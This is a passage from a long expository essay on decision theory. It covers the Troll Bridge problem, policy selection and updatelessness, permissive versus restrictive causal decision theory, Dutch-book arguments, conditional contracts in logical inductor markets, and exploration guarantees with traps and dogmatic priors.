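The other family of proposals keeps the market unchanged but changes when the agent decides. It comes from problems where an agent does worse because it knows more. Suppose a reliable predictor works out a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. An agent that has already worked out that the digit is even sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Before working it out, the agent would have valued a policy of paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned such facts, and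 a logically updateless agent does this even for facts it learns by reasoning.

*Predictable Exploration* sketches a way to approximate this, with the caveat that it is a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". Demski develops the scheme in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, where the agent picks its policy using an inductor's prices at an early stage, f(n). That policy determines how the agent will use the information available at the later stage. The list of available policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one. It has to grow slowly, since otherwise the estimates for most of its policies would be unreliable, and the policy that looked best would usually be one the inductor had overrated.

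The scheme handles the predictor with the digit of π if the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. It also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor, and so has time to work out what the predictor did. The predictor fills the closed box if it is, for example, 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. An agent that decides after working out what the predictor did gains by taking both boxes, and the predictor can learn to expect this. An agent that selects a policy early can do better. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose, so the best policy is to take only the closed box. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, the agent learns to take the $10 because exploring gives it accurate beliefs about the results of its policies.

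Troll Bridge looks like another problem of this kind, since the agent crosses safely until it learns something. Policy selection would succeed if the early stage chose the policy "cross unless exploring" and stuck to it whatever the later stage proved. In the same post, however, Demski says he is fairly sure that policy selection fails here. His argument, an unchecked sketch, is that the early stage eventually finds the Löbian proof and from then on expects every policy of crossing to have the payoff of an explosion.

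The digit of π and the Löbian proof differ in how hard they are to find. Each round can use a new digit, and the digits can get harder as fast as the early stage gets more powerful, so the early stage never finds them. But a single proof of fixed length covers all large enough rounds at the bridge, so a slower f only delays the failure. Demski doesn't count the delay as a solution, though it might be enough for an agent that will meet only a limited number of bridges.

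A slow f has its own drawback, because the agent keeps choosing policies with the crude beliefs of a market that has barely started trading. If f never grew, the early stage would never receive a long proof, but it would also learn nothing from the agent's experience. The policy has to be chosen after the early beliefs have become sensible and before the harmful information arrives. Demski offers no principle for finding that moment, and regards policy selection as a dirty trick that happens to solve many problems.

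Several people tried to improve on the choice of f in the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then how to handle each. Demski replied that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise the problems, let alone solve them. Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer in which an earlier stage, f(f(n)), decides how the stage f(n) should choose. *Predictable Exploration* raises the same possibility and the same difficulty of identifying the earliest stage one would trust with any power. Martín Soto thought that extra layers could help in particular cases but left in place the basic trade-off between an early state that has updated on too little and a late one that has updated on too much. In Soto's view, nobody can find the right point in general without already knowing which information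 the agent should use.

### Deciding to stop thinking

Policy selection fixes the moment of decision in advance. In a long exchange with Demski, collected in *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*, Chantiel suggested that a more flexible agent might notice for itself when further thought is dangerous. Chantiel imagined standing at the bridge and reasoning that, since the troll punishes only bad reasons and Chantiel is generally reasonable, crossing would probably be fine. Chantiel would then cross, making sure not to think about it any more.

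Demski asked what reasoning would lead the agent to stop there. Thinking longer usually helps, so the agent needs a reason to make an exception. If its reason is that it has seen where the Löbian proof leads, it has already seen the proof. He also pointed out, in the comments on *Troll Bridge*, that the proof is short, so an agent that looks at a few proofs before considering whether to look at more may already have seen the harmful one.

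Chantiel then made the proposal more specific. The agent would follow evidential decision theory (EDT), with an additional action called "stop thinking about this". It would calculate the expected utility of that action, as it would for any other, often enough to have few thoughts between checks. It might also choose its own method of searching for proofs, and pick one that gives a warning before reaching anything harmful.

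Demski had three objections. The first was that standard EDT can't stop partway, because it has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act. The proposal therefore needs an agent that can already choose whether to think longer, such as one built on a logical inductor. The second was that such an agent comes with few guarantees. If it wrongly decides that a line of thought is harmful, it never follows that line and so never discovers the mistake. The third was a problem he had already met with policy selection. Because the proof is short, the agent has to stop thinking early, when an inductor's beliefs are still bad.

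Chantiel could have pressed one reply harder. According to the Löbian argument, an agent that could prove crossing was bad would cross only for bad reasons. But an agent that manages its own thinking might cross because it steered away from that proof. The agent would consider this sensible, so the troll should have no reason to blow up the bridge, and the argument for an explosion fails. Chantiel admitted that a more complicated proof might still apply to such agents. Even so, the reply shows that the agent need not rely on luck to miss an existing proof, because if it reliably avoids such proofs, there may not be one.

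That only moves the difficulty to the word "reliably", because the agent must avoid this proof and still accept ordinary proofs that an action is bad, such as a proof that a bridge cannot carry the agent's weight. Demski readily agreed that there are many things to try, but argued that the proposal assumes an agent that applies reasoning exactly as far as it helps, and that building such an agent is one of the open problems.

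### Rolling back beliefs

If the agent does come across the proof, it could try to forget it. In Chantiel's version, the agent restores the beliefs it had before it started that line of reasoning, marks the line as forbidden, and explores a different one. Deciding when to do this is hard, because an agent that rolled back every thought that lowered its expected utility would discard all bad news and end up deluded. Chantiel proposed letting the agent choose its own rollback rule by EDT. The agent should be able to see that deleting all bad news would work out badly, and that rolling back any Troll Bridge proof would work well.

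Demski dislikes rollback solutions in general and gave Chantiel several reasons. An agent that returned completely to its earlier state would repeat its reasoning and find the same proof, so something has to be different the second time, such as the mark on the forbidden path. But then the agent is not in its earlier state. It can notice the mark, ask why it is there, and perhaps work out what it was supposed to forget. To prevent this, the decision to roll back would have to use only information the agent had before it took the path. An agent that could decide this way could also decline to take the path, so the proposal again amounts to stopping early.

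Even if the agent does somehow become truly ignorant again, it may still suffer because the world responds to what it once knew. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one particular action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that this scheme exists. An agent that realises this can collect the reward. If it instead rolls back to its earlier state of knowledge, it no longer knows which action to take, and the being punishes it for taking the wrong one. Demski calls this kind of approach "phony updatelessness", since the agent tries to pass as one that never knew while keeping some of the benefits of having known.

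This example is a good objection to rollback as a general method, but it is weaker for Troll Bridge. The troll reacts to the agent's reason for crossing, and in the standard problem it doesn't punish an agent for having once seen a proof. The earlier objection is better here, that the agent cannot both forget the proof and remember to avoid it.

### The charge that looseness is unprincipled

Demski has a broader complaint about agents that reason logically "with some looseness", as he puts it in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He accepts that looseness can block the proof, but he worries that improving such an agent's beliefs by tying them more closely to logic makes the agent do much worse at the bridge.

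The reasons for tying an agent's probabilities more closely to its proofs are the same ones that justify logical induction. If an agent's probabilities lag behind what it has proved, a bettor can take money from it without risk. The losses may be small, but the agent gets nothing in return. Every consideration about belief that Demski knows of favours closing this gap. Advising the agent to leave the gap open here would mean telling it to avoid sure losses in every case but this one, which he calls an unprincipled exception.

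Appel's market illustrates the complaint. The only fault in its beliefs is a gap that closes too slowly, and the obvious fix is to let traders with a proof bet as much as they like. That change restores the loophole, and the agent may stop crossing. A designer who didn't have Troll Bridge in mind would see no reason not to make the change, and presumably neither would an agent that could improve its own reasoning.

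The capped market's looseness causes real losses only if someone collects them, and in a logical inductor the traders are part of the agent's own machinery. To profit without limit from the capped market, a trader has to make bets that grow much faster than its wealth. A rule against such bets isn't strange, since it lets traders gain influence only as fast as they make money and applies to all sentences, not just those about Troll Bridge. If Appel is right that all the theorems survive, the standard criterion is stronger than those theorems require, and someone could argue that the weaker criterion is the better definition. Appel doesn't make this argument, and it would be more convincing if the cap had some motive besides Troll Bridge.

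Demski qualifies his complaint in the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He says he does not want to argue that an agent is defective if it fails to respect logic, and he doubts that he could produce a decision problem on which it would do poorly. He finds it plausible that good learning algorithms get past the troll by discarding any internal model that would keep them from crossing. He still insists on respect for logic because he considers logical reasoning an important part of rationality, so a theory that leaves it out teaches us less. A highly capable learner presumably does something like logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm does not explicitly include logic, and we would still want to know how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof. If the learner came to rely on rules much like PA's, a troll could punish it for a fault much like inconsistency.

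The objection concerns explanation more than performance. Demski calls the loose approach very interesting and would like to see it pursued, especially if someone found a principled reason for the looseness. He told Chantiel that any solution must let the agent's expectations about an action differ from what it can prove about that action, and that stopping early and rolling back also do this. But under those proposals, the proof is still evidence about crossing, and the agent has to find a way to ignore it. Demski would rather keep the agent's beliefs fully responsive to proof and deny that this kind of proof settles what would happen if the agent crossed.

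## The view that counterfactuals need not follow proofs

Eisenstat took Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory (CDT), in the broad sense used in discussions of the problem. On this view, an agent can prove "if I cross, I get −10" and still expect +10 from crossing, because the proved sentence does not describe what would happen if the agent crossed.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says he resisted this conclusion for a long time. He could see that CDT gets the agent across the bridge, but he wanted to know what logical causality was and which counterfactuals were correct, and he doubted that anyone could tell him. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think a theory of counterfactuals had to answer those questions.

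### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Demski explains Eisenstat's position by comparing it to probability theory. The laws of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 1, but the laws do not specify how confident anyone should be that it will rain. The people who worked out these laws would have gone astray if they had first tried to find the objectively correct belief for every situation. Demski calls the corresponding view of counterfactuals the "subjective theory". It holds that a wide range of counterfactual beliefs can be rational, and that the task is to find the few constraints that rule out the irrational ones.

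He states one constraint. Let C(A|B) mean "if B were the case, A would be the case", where A and B can be any statements. The axiom is:

C(A|B) and B together imply A

Suppose an agent believes it would get 10 if it crossed. If it crosses and gets −10, the axiom implies that this belief was false. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. The axiom implies nothing about actions the agent does not take, so the agent's beliefs about them are almost unconstrained.

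Demski calls the minimal theory permissive CDT. It consists of this axiom, perhaps some other axioms weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the rule that the agent takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. It has no forced exploration and no chicken rule, which is unnecessary because a counterfactual expectation, unlike a conditional one, is still defined when the agent is certain it will not take the action.

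### Where the proof breaks

The proof for the probabilistic agent assumes that PA proves "crossing implies −10" and that the agent crosses. The next step is to infer that the agent expects −10 from crossing, and so must have crossed because of the chicken rule. This inference is correct for an agent that uses conditional expectations.

The inference fails for an agent that uses counterfactual expectations, because the axiom does not let it infer C(A|B) from "B implies A". The agent can still expect +10 from crossing, cross for that reason, and find that the bridge holds. A proof of "crossing implies −10" would then not make the statement true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

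The axiom still causes some difficulty. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, then "crossing would give 10" and "the agent crosses" cannot both be true, because together they imply a payoff of 10. An agent that respects logic must therefore give these two statements probabilities that add up to at most 1. Suppose it is 90% sure that crossing would give 10 and thinks that otherwise crossing would give −10. Its counterfactual expectation is then +8, so it crosses, although it must be at least 90% sure that it won't. An agent that could predict its own behaviour well would not stay in this state. Whether an agent using permissive CDT crosses therefore depends on what else we assume about its counterfactuals and self-knowledge. Demski lists the question of which axioms are compatible with crossing as open.

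### Supposing an action as learning it

The opposite view, which Demski calls the inferential theory, is the main intuition behind evidential decision theory (EDT). On this view, an agent should work out the consequences of an action as if it had just learned that it takes that action. An agent that reasons with probabilities updates on the action, and one that reasons with proofs adds the statement that it takes the action as an axiom. Any theory of how to form beliefs therefore also gives a theory of how to choose, without a separate account of counterfactuals.

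That simplicity also causes the trouble at the bridge. Anyone who knows "crossing implies −10" and then learns "I cross" must conclude "I get −10". If supposing an action is the same as learning that it happens, the agent must draw this conclusion when it merely considers crossing. A proof that crossing is bad will then keep it off the bridge, which is the step the Löbian argument needs. Demski expects almost every version of the inferential theory to fail in this way, and thinks the theory is probably wrong. This conclusion depends on his view that refusing to cross is a mistake. The commenter who defended refusal by comparing an action to a new axiom was applying the inferential theory and accepting the result.

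Jessica Taylor defended a position she called counterfactual nonrealism, which seemed to Demski to combine the subjective and inferential theories. He was surprised that she thought the two theories were so close, since they start from very different intuitions. But he also wants to combine them, because he thinks permissive CDT is wrong too.

### The Dutch book

Demski objects that a bookie can exploit permissive CDT. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts because each looks good when offered, but that together guarantee a loss. Demski argues that a bookie can make one against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an action to which it gives positive probability.

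In a small version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the open box holds $1, the closed box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. Suppose a permissive CDT agent thinks it is 50% likely to take only the closed box. It therefore thinks the closed box is 50% likely to be full, and it also thinks its choice can't change what the box holds. Its counterfactual expectations are $5 for taking only the closed box and $6 for taking both. Its conditional expectations are $10 and $1, because the predictor is never wrong.

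1. Before the agent starts to choose, the bookie offers it a ticket for $1. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays $6 minus the amount in the boxes. If the agent takes only the closed box, the ticket pays nothing.
2. The agent values the ticket by its conditional expectations, because it is betting on its choice and not yet making it. If it takes both boxes, they will contain $1 and the ticket will pay $5. The chance of this is 50%, so the ticket is worth $2.50, and the agent buys it.
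3. While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. When it considers taking both boxes, it expects them to contain $6, so it expects nothing from the ticket. When it considers taking only the closed box, the ticket is worthless anyway. It sells in either case.
4. Whatever it chooses, the agent has lost 50 cents.

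The bookie needs to know what the agent believes, but not which choice it will make. How much the bookie can take depends on how likely the agent thinks the action is. If the agent thought there was only a 1% chance that it would take both boxes, a ticket of this kind would be worth about 10 cents to it. The agent therefore loses little money if its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for actions it hardly ever takes.

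In Demski's earlier version of the argument, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the agent is offered the first bet while it is deciding and the second just after. The example is Death in Damascus, in which the agent can stay or run, and Death predicts where it will go and waits there. A CDT agent does each with probability 50%, and while it is choosing it expects a 50% chance of escape. It will therefore pay 1 for a side bet that returns 3 if it survives, because it expects to gain 0.5 on average. Once it has acted, it sees that it has no chance of surviving, so it accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The two bets together lose it 0.5 for certain.

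A commenter pointed out that a side bet can change the decision it is meant to exploit. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being struck by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent will go right only if a ray has hit it, so its conditional expectation for going right is −1,010, while its counterfactual expectation is about −10. To exploit this difference in the original way, the bookie has to get the agent to go right, for instance by charging 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray has struck. But the bet makes going right the better choice, so going right is no longer evidence of a ray, and the two expectations no longer differ. Demski answered by making the bets tiny and offering the first one before the decision. The ticket in the Newcomb example is also offered before the decision, and it does not affect the choice because the agent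 considers it worthless whichever option it examines.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), published in a philosophy journal, makes a related argument. It describes a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book with bets at different times. Eisenstat had favoured something like permissive CDT for some time but eventually accepted Demski's argument.

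### Where the agent's uncertainty comes from

The main objection to the Dutch book is that an agent may know what it is going to do. If it is certain to take the action with the highest expectation and knows which one that is, it gives the others probability 0 and will not pay for tickets about them. The argument then shows only that the two expectations must agree for the action the agent takes, which a supporter of CDT can accept. In the small Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain to take both boxes expects $1 from doing so on either calculation. The calculations differ only for taking the closed box alone, which is worth nothing under CDT and $10 under EDT.

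Forced exploration would give every action a positive probability, but a commenter argued that the Dutch book then fails for another reason. Suppose the agent chooses one action, and a random process occasionally makes it take a different one. The agent first buys a ticket about an action that it will take only by exploring. It then chooses its favourite action and decides to sell the ticket. It loses nothing by selling if its choice goes through, because the ticket is then worthless. The ticket is valuable only when the random process overrides the choice. The agent would keep the ticket in that case if it could, but it does not control whether the ticket is sold.

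The commenter also considered an agent that is uncertain only because it expects to learn something before it chooses. The ticket must then specify whether it refers to the agent's expectations before or after learning this. If it refers to the earlier expectations, the agent may have changed its mind by the time it chooses, and may no longer think the ticket worthless. If it refers to the later ones, the agent won't buy the ticket, because it knows it won't take an action that looks worse at that point.

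Demski agreed that his argument does not apply to an agent that knows its action, but he doubted that an agent should often know this. An agent can follow a deterministic rule without knowing the result in advance, and a logical inductor is typically unsure which of its own estimates will be highest. He conceded that the exploring agent is not Dutch-booked, but objected that CDT still recommends a Dutch book, since it advises selling the ticket whatever the agent does.

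The reply about exploration is weaker than the reply about logical inductors, because advice that the agent cannot carry out does it no harm. Logical inductors are unsure what they will do because their computing time is limited, so their uncertainty does not require a random process.

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* was less convinced by Dutch book arguments in general, since they may not carry over to an agent that is part of the world it bets on. Demski called this a sensible position. He said his case rests on how much ordinary probabilistic reasoning seems able to do without anyone having to question its assumptions, rather than on Dutch books being especially compelling.

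### Agreement in fact, difference under a supposition

The Dutch book seems to lead back to EDT, which makes the two expectations equal by using conditional expectations for everything, and so fails at the bridge. In April 2021 Demski proposed a compromise. To avoid the Dutch book, an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations must be equal in the situations it actually faces, but the agent doesn't have to calculate one from the other, and the two can differ under a false supposition.

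He illustrates this with an agent that happens to have suitable expectations. It expects +10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, both counterfactually and conditionally, so a bookie has no difference to exploit. It chooses by its counterfactual expectations. The Löbian argument now goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves "crossing implies −10".
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, because its probabilities respect logic.
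3. Its counterfactual expectation does not depend on the proof and stays at +10, so the agent crosses.
4. It has crossed because crossing looked better, which is a good reason. The troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets +10.
5. So supposing that PA proves "crossing implies −10" has not shown that crossing gives −10, and Löb's theorem does not apply.
6. The agent does in fact cross and get +10, so "crossing implies −10" is false. If PA proves only truths, it has no proof of this statement.
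7. With no such proof, the agent's conditional expectation never falls, and it still equals the counterfactual one.

The two expectations differ only in steps 2 to 4, under a supposition that turns out to be false. This difference blocks the argument, but no bookie can ever bet on it. Appel's capped market works similarly, in that the agent would have crossed anyway and so never sees the harmful proof.

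An agent of this kind can also take the calculated risk that Demski expected of a probabilistic agent. Suppose that the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, and that the agent thinks this 1% likely. It crosses whether or not PA is consistent, so crossing is no evidence about PA. Its conditional expectation for crossing is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8

Its counterfactual expectation can also be 9.8. The EDT agent expected a certain explosion because only an inconsistent PA would have made it cross.

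The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that such a troll punishes everyone who decides differently from EDT, so there is no longer a dilemma.

In Newcomb's problem, the compromise also gives a different result from a theory that considers only what an action causes. The agent's conditional expectations favour taking only the closed box, so if its counterfactual expectations agree with them, it takes only that box and gets the $10.

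In the illustration, the two expectations agree because Demski chose them that way. One commenter granted that this shows crossing can be rational, but thought it was far from a theory of counterfactuals. Another agent could start with a counterfactual expectation of −10 for crossing, never cross, and never find a reason to change its mind. In the commenter's view, Demski had taken the right answer from the description of the problem and put it into the agent's starting beliefs.

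Demski wants a theory, which he calls restrictive CDT, that produces this agreement. It would add constraints to permissive CDT that are strong enough for an agent with good feedback to learn counterfactual expectations that approach its conditional ones. But the constraints must not make the agent's counterfactuals follow every proof. For example, a rule that allowed the agent to infer C(A|B) from "B implies A" would again stop it from crossing.

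### A bet that traders cannot take apart

Demski suggests two possible ways to get such a theory. One is to find more axioms for C(A|B), and the other is to base the agent's expectations on a new kind of bet in the logical inductor's market.

Suppose traders can bet that the agent will be safe if it crosses. The bet pays $1 if the agent crosses safely, pays nothing if the bridge blows up, and refunds the price if the agent stays off the bridge. Traders can build this bet from ordinary shares by buying one share in "the agent crosses safely" and enough shares in "the agent stays off" to cover the refund. The fair price of the combination is the ordinary conditional probability that the agent is safe given that it crosses. But once PA proves "crossing implies −10", the share in "the agent crosses safely" becomes worthless, and the conditional probability drops to zero.

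Demski proposes selling the whole bet as a single conditional contract that traders cannot split into ordinary shares. A proof does not settle this contract. It pays out only after the agent has crossed and the result is known, and if the agent stays off, the buyer gets a refund. With some made-up prices, the proof has the following effect:

| | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share in "the agent crosses" | 80 cents | 80 cents |
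| Share in "the agent crosses safely" | 76 cents | 0 |
| Conditional probability of safety (second row divided by first) | 0.95 | 0 |
| Conditional contract on safety | 95 cents | 95 cents |
| Expected utility of crossing, using the conditional probability | +9 | −10 |
| Expected utility of crossing, using the contract | +9 | +9 |

An agent that uses the contract price crosses in both cases. A trader that believes the proof can sell the contract for 95 cents. If the agent stays off the bridge, the trader refunds the price. If the agent crosses safely, the trader pays $1 and loses 5 cents. The trader makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge actually blows up, in which case it keeps the 95 cents.

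A trader could still get around this by combining the contract with ordinary shares. At the prices in the table, a share in "the agent stays off" costs 20 cents. The trader sells the contract for 95 cents and spends 19 cents on 0.95 of such a share. If the agent stays off, this holding pays 95 cents, which covers the refund. If the bridge blows up, the trader owes nothing. The trader keeps 76 cents in both cases and would lose money only if the agent crossed safely, which the proof rules out.

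This is another Dutch book. Demski can reply that it is harmless because the proof never appears, but the market's rules must also work under the supposition that it does. Appel found that the standard algorithm lets traders bet without limit on whatever a proof makes safe. If the market's rules also allow this, traders will drive down the price of the contract as soon as the proof appears, the agent will stay off the bridge, and the Löbian argument will work again. The market would need a rule that prevents this, and Demski's sketch doesn't include one.

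Demski calls the proposal "a radical rejection of the ratio formula for conditional probability", which defines the probability of A given B as P(A and B) divided by P(B). Some philosophers reject the formula as a definition because it gives no answer when P(B) is 0, but Demski says they still accept it in other cases. He would let the contract price differ from the ratio even when P(B) is well above 0.

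The agent probably also needs the chicken rule again. If it never takes an action, every contract about that action ends in a refund, so the price means nothing. Demski does not think that bringing back the rule ruins the proposal, although the troll in the probabilistic problem punishes that rule. If the agent crosses, either the rule or the contract price made it cross. The price is a good reason to cross, so PA cannot prove that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses.

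Demski admits that the contract "sounds like a huge hack". He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone had already worked out something similar for logical induction, but they could not quickly reconstruct it, and that version probably did respond to proofs. He also thinks his agent could still refuse to cross if the wrong traders start with most of the money. He describes himself as "making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible", which does not show that refusing to cross is irrational.

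*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* presents all this as a research programme, and Demski says there that he has not concretely constructed any of the ways out. Commenters later asked what had become of the programme, and one outlined a theory in which counterfactuals match conditional expectations when the agent explores, provided that exploratory actions have the same results as deliberate ones. The commenter said that an agent using this theory crosses the bridge and cooperates with a copy of itself, but had not fully formalised the theory and had no account of how an agent would learn the counterfactuals.

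### Whether the agent ignores conclusive evidence

Demski's agent would cross even if it had a proof that crossing gives −10. Proof is the strongest evidence there is, so the agent seems to be ignoring conclusive evidence. Similarly, an engineer who proved that a bridge could not bear a lorry's weight and then drove the lorry across would be misjudging what would happen if they crossed.

Demski answers that the agent's counterfactuals must fit the results it observes. After it has crossed often enough in similar circumstances, its expectation for crossing should match what happened. He thinks it would be irrational for the agent to keep expecting −10 if crossing had never given it −10. If the bridge blew up, the axiom would refute the agent's belief that crossing gives 10, and the traders who had bet on a safe crossing would lose money.

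This answer also applies to the engineer. Proofs about loads and materials reliably predict which bridges collapse, so traders who rely on them make money. The market can learn that a proof of "B implies A" is usually an excellent reason to bet on A given B, and can learn to make an exception for a proof whose conclusion keeps conflicting with experience. The agent would therefore take most proofs seriously because of their good record, without having to follow every one.

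If the agent crosses because of its counterfactual expectation and the troll punishes only crossings caused by the chicken rule, "crossing implies −10" is false. PA could prove it only if PA proved some falsehoods, and then its proofs would not be conclusive. The agent would have more reason to worry about the original troll, which blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, because finding such a proof would give it new grounds for suspecting an inconsistency. A sensible agent would then lower its counterfactual expectation for crossing, and if that expectation fell far enough, it would stay off the bridge. But it would be weighing a risk, as Demski wanted, and it could still cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001.

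One commenter objected that Demski had not identified a false step in the agent's reasoning. Demski replied that the mistake is in the step from "crossing implies −10" to a low expected value for crossing. The first is a material implication, the ordinary "if … then" of logic, while the second requires a counterfactual. He suggested that the faulty rule might be the one that infers "A would certainly be false if B were true" from "A and B are not both true". The commenter thought this only restated the proposal to use C(A|B) in place of ordinary implication.

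The criticism is fair as long as nobody has explained how the agent gets its counterfactuals. Demski's appeal to observed results could explain this, but only if the agent has results to observe. An agent that starts out expecting −10 from crossing and never crosses will keep that expectation, and neither the axiom nor the conditional contract will correct it.

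## The guarantee that an agent keeps observing each option

Demski hopes to prove that a well-designed agent does not avoid an option forever without testing it. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he conceded that someone might find another harmful argument that loose counterfactuals fail to block, and offered this guarantee as a second safeguard. He wrote that the agent at the bridge never learns the empirical distribution (how often each outcome actually follows crossing) because it refuses to observe one case. A guarantee that this never happens would block "a whole range of Troll-Bridge-like arguments".

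A troll-style argument is meant to show that an agent avoids some option forever. If the agent provably takes every option infinitely often, that conclusion is false, so some step of the argument must fail for this agent, even if nobody can say which. Demski thinks a convincing optimality result should dispose of many decision-theoretic paradoxes in this way. He has not proved the theorem, and makes the claim only "if my learning-theoretic ideas go through".

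### From a disagreement to an experiment

Demski's agent has two expectations for crossing. It acts on the counterfactual one, and the conditional one follows its proofs. His reason for thinking that the agent will keep testing an option runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the two expectations for crossing go on disagreeing, however long the agent runs.
2. Crossing would provide evidence about which is right, since a counterfactual about an action has to match what happens when the agent takes that action.
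3. The agent could use this evidence in every later round. If it cares enough about later rounds, the evidence is worth more than one bad crossing would cost.
4. The agent therefore crosses, and does so again for as long as the disagreement lasts.
5. If the disagreement never ended, the agent would cross infinitely often. Both expectations would then approach the observed frequencies, and so approach each other, which contradicts step 1.

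According to Demski, this happens in the limit as the agent discounts the future less and less, and only if the agent isn't worried about traps. A trap is an action whose bad result the agent can never undo or make up for.

Steps 3 and 4 describe value-of-information exploration, in which an agent tries an action because it expects what it learns to be worth more than the utility it loses in the short term. Forced exploration ignores that loss. If an agent tries each action in 1% of rounds, and one action is pressing a button that destroys the world, it has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 100 rounds. Demski leaves forced exploration out of permissive CDT for this reason. But value-of-information exploration requires an agent that adds up utility over many rounds. A standard LIDT agent maximises only the current round's utility, so it never has a reason to give up utility for information.

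### How much doubt is enough

Demski gives no figures for step 3. The following example, which is not his, gives an idea of the sizes involved. An agent comes to the bridge every day and values a payoff tomorrow at γ times the same payoff today, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent thinks there is a probability q that every crossing yields 10. Otherwise, the first crossing yields −10, and the agent survives but never crosses again. Staying off the bridge yields 0.

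If crossing is good, the agent can collect 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1−γ). One trial is therefore worth

q × 10/(1−γ) − (1−q) × 10

This is positive when q is greater than (1−γ)/(2−γ):

| Discount factor γ | Smallest q that justifies a trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% |

An agent with γ = 0.99 will cross once even if it is almost 99% sure that the bridge will blow up. This strongly supports Demski's idea, because a patient agent needs only a little doubt to try crossing.

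If q is exactly 0, however, a trial is worth −10 at every discount factor. The Löbian proof sets q to 0 for the EDT agent, so the agent expects to learn nothing by crossing. It also has no disagreement between expectations to settle, because it has only the conditional one. The guarantee therefore can't help an EDT agent that has accepted the proof. It applies to an agent with counterfactual expectations that no proof has made certain, and only Demski's other proposal, if it works, provides such an agent.

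Some doubt at the start may not be enough either if the results of crossing vary. Suppose the agent gives even odds to two hypotheses. On the good one, crossing yields 10 nine times in ten and otherwise ends in an explosion, which yields −10. On the bad one, these frequencies are reversed. Each explosion divides the odds of the good hypothesis by 9, so three in a row reduce them to 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.14%. That is too low for an agent with γ = 0.99 to try again, even if one more crossing would settle the question completely. On a good bridge, the first three crossings all end in explosions one time in a thousand, and the agent then never crosses again.

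A more patient agent tolerates a longer run of bad luck, so the chance of this mistake shrinks as γ approaches 1, but it stays above zero at any fixed γ. A guarantee that the agent observes each option "infinitely often" is therefore too strong for a single agent with a fixed discount factor. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post on the relevant theory, allows for this by stating its results in the limit as γ tends to 1. The regret of a policy in an environment is how much worse it does, on average, than the best policy for that environment. A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ tends to 1.

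The post also gives a theorem that comes close to step 3. If a learnable class of environments is countable and a prior gives each environment in it positive probability, then an agent that maximises its expected total payoff under that prior learns the class, in the sense just defined. The agent doesn't have to be forced to explore, since it gives up payoff for information only when it expects to benefit overall. In the bridge example, the condition on the prior requires q to be strictly between 0 and 1. But the theorem is about ordinary Bayesian agents, which don't search for proofs about themselves, and it guarantees low regret, not that the agent tries every option.

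### Traps

The example changes a great deal if an explosion is final. Suppose that staying off now pays 1 a day, and that an explosion costs 10 and also destroys the agent, which earns nothing afterwards. A trial is worthwhile only if

q × 10/(1−γ) − (1−q) × 10 > 1/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99 the agent needs q to be above about 10.9%, and as γ approaches 1 the requirement falls only to 10%. An agent that gives a safe crossing a 5% chance will never cross, however patient it is, because patience also makes it value the days it would lose. This is not unreasonable, though the agent may be wrong about the bridge and never find out.

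With traps, there may be no good policy. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* takes an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In one environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven forever and going right leads to hell forever. In a second environment, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability p ends up in hell with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, whatever the discount factor, so the pair of environments is not learnable.

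An agent can also be stuck because of a trap that exists only in its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected discounted reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They take any computable policy and build what they call a dogmatic prior around it, as follows:

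1. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable environments.
2. Add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever after the first deviation.
3. Give this environment 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary prior, where ε is a small positive number. Its probability is then 1/(1+ε), and the ordinary prior keeps ε/(1+ε).

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change these weights. A deviation is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

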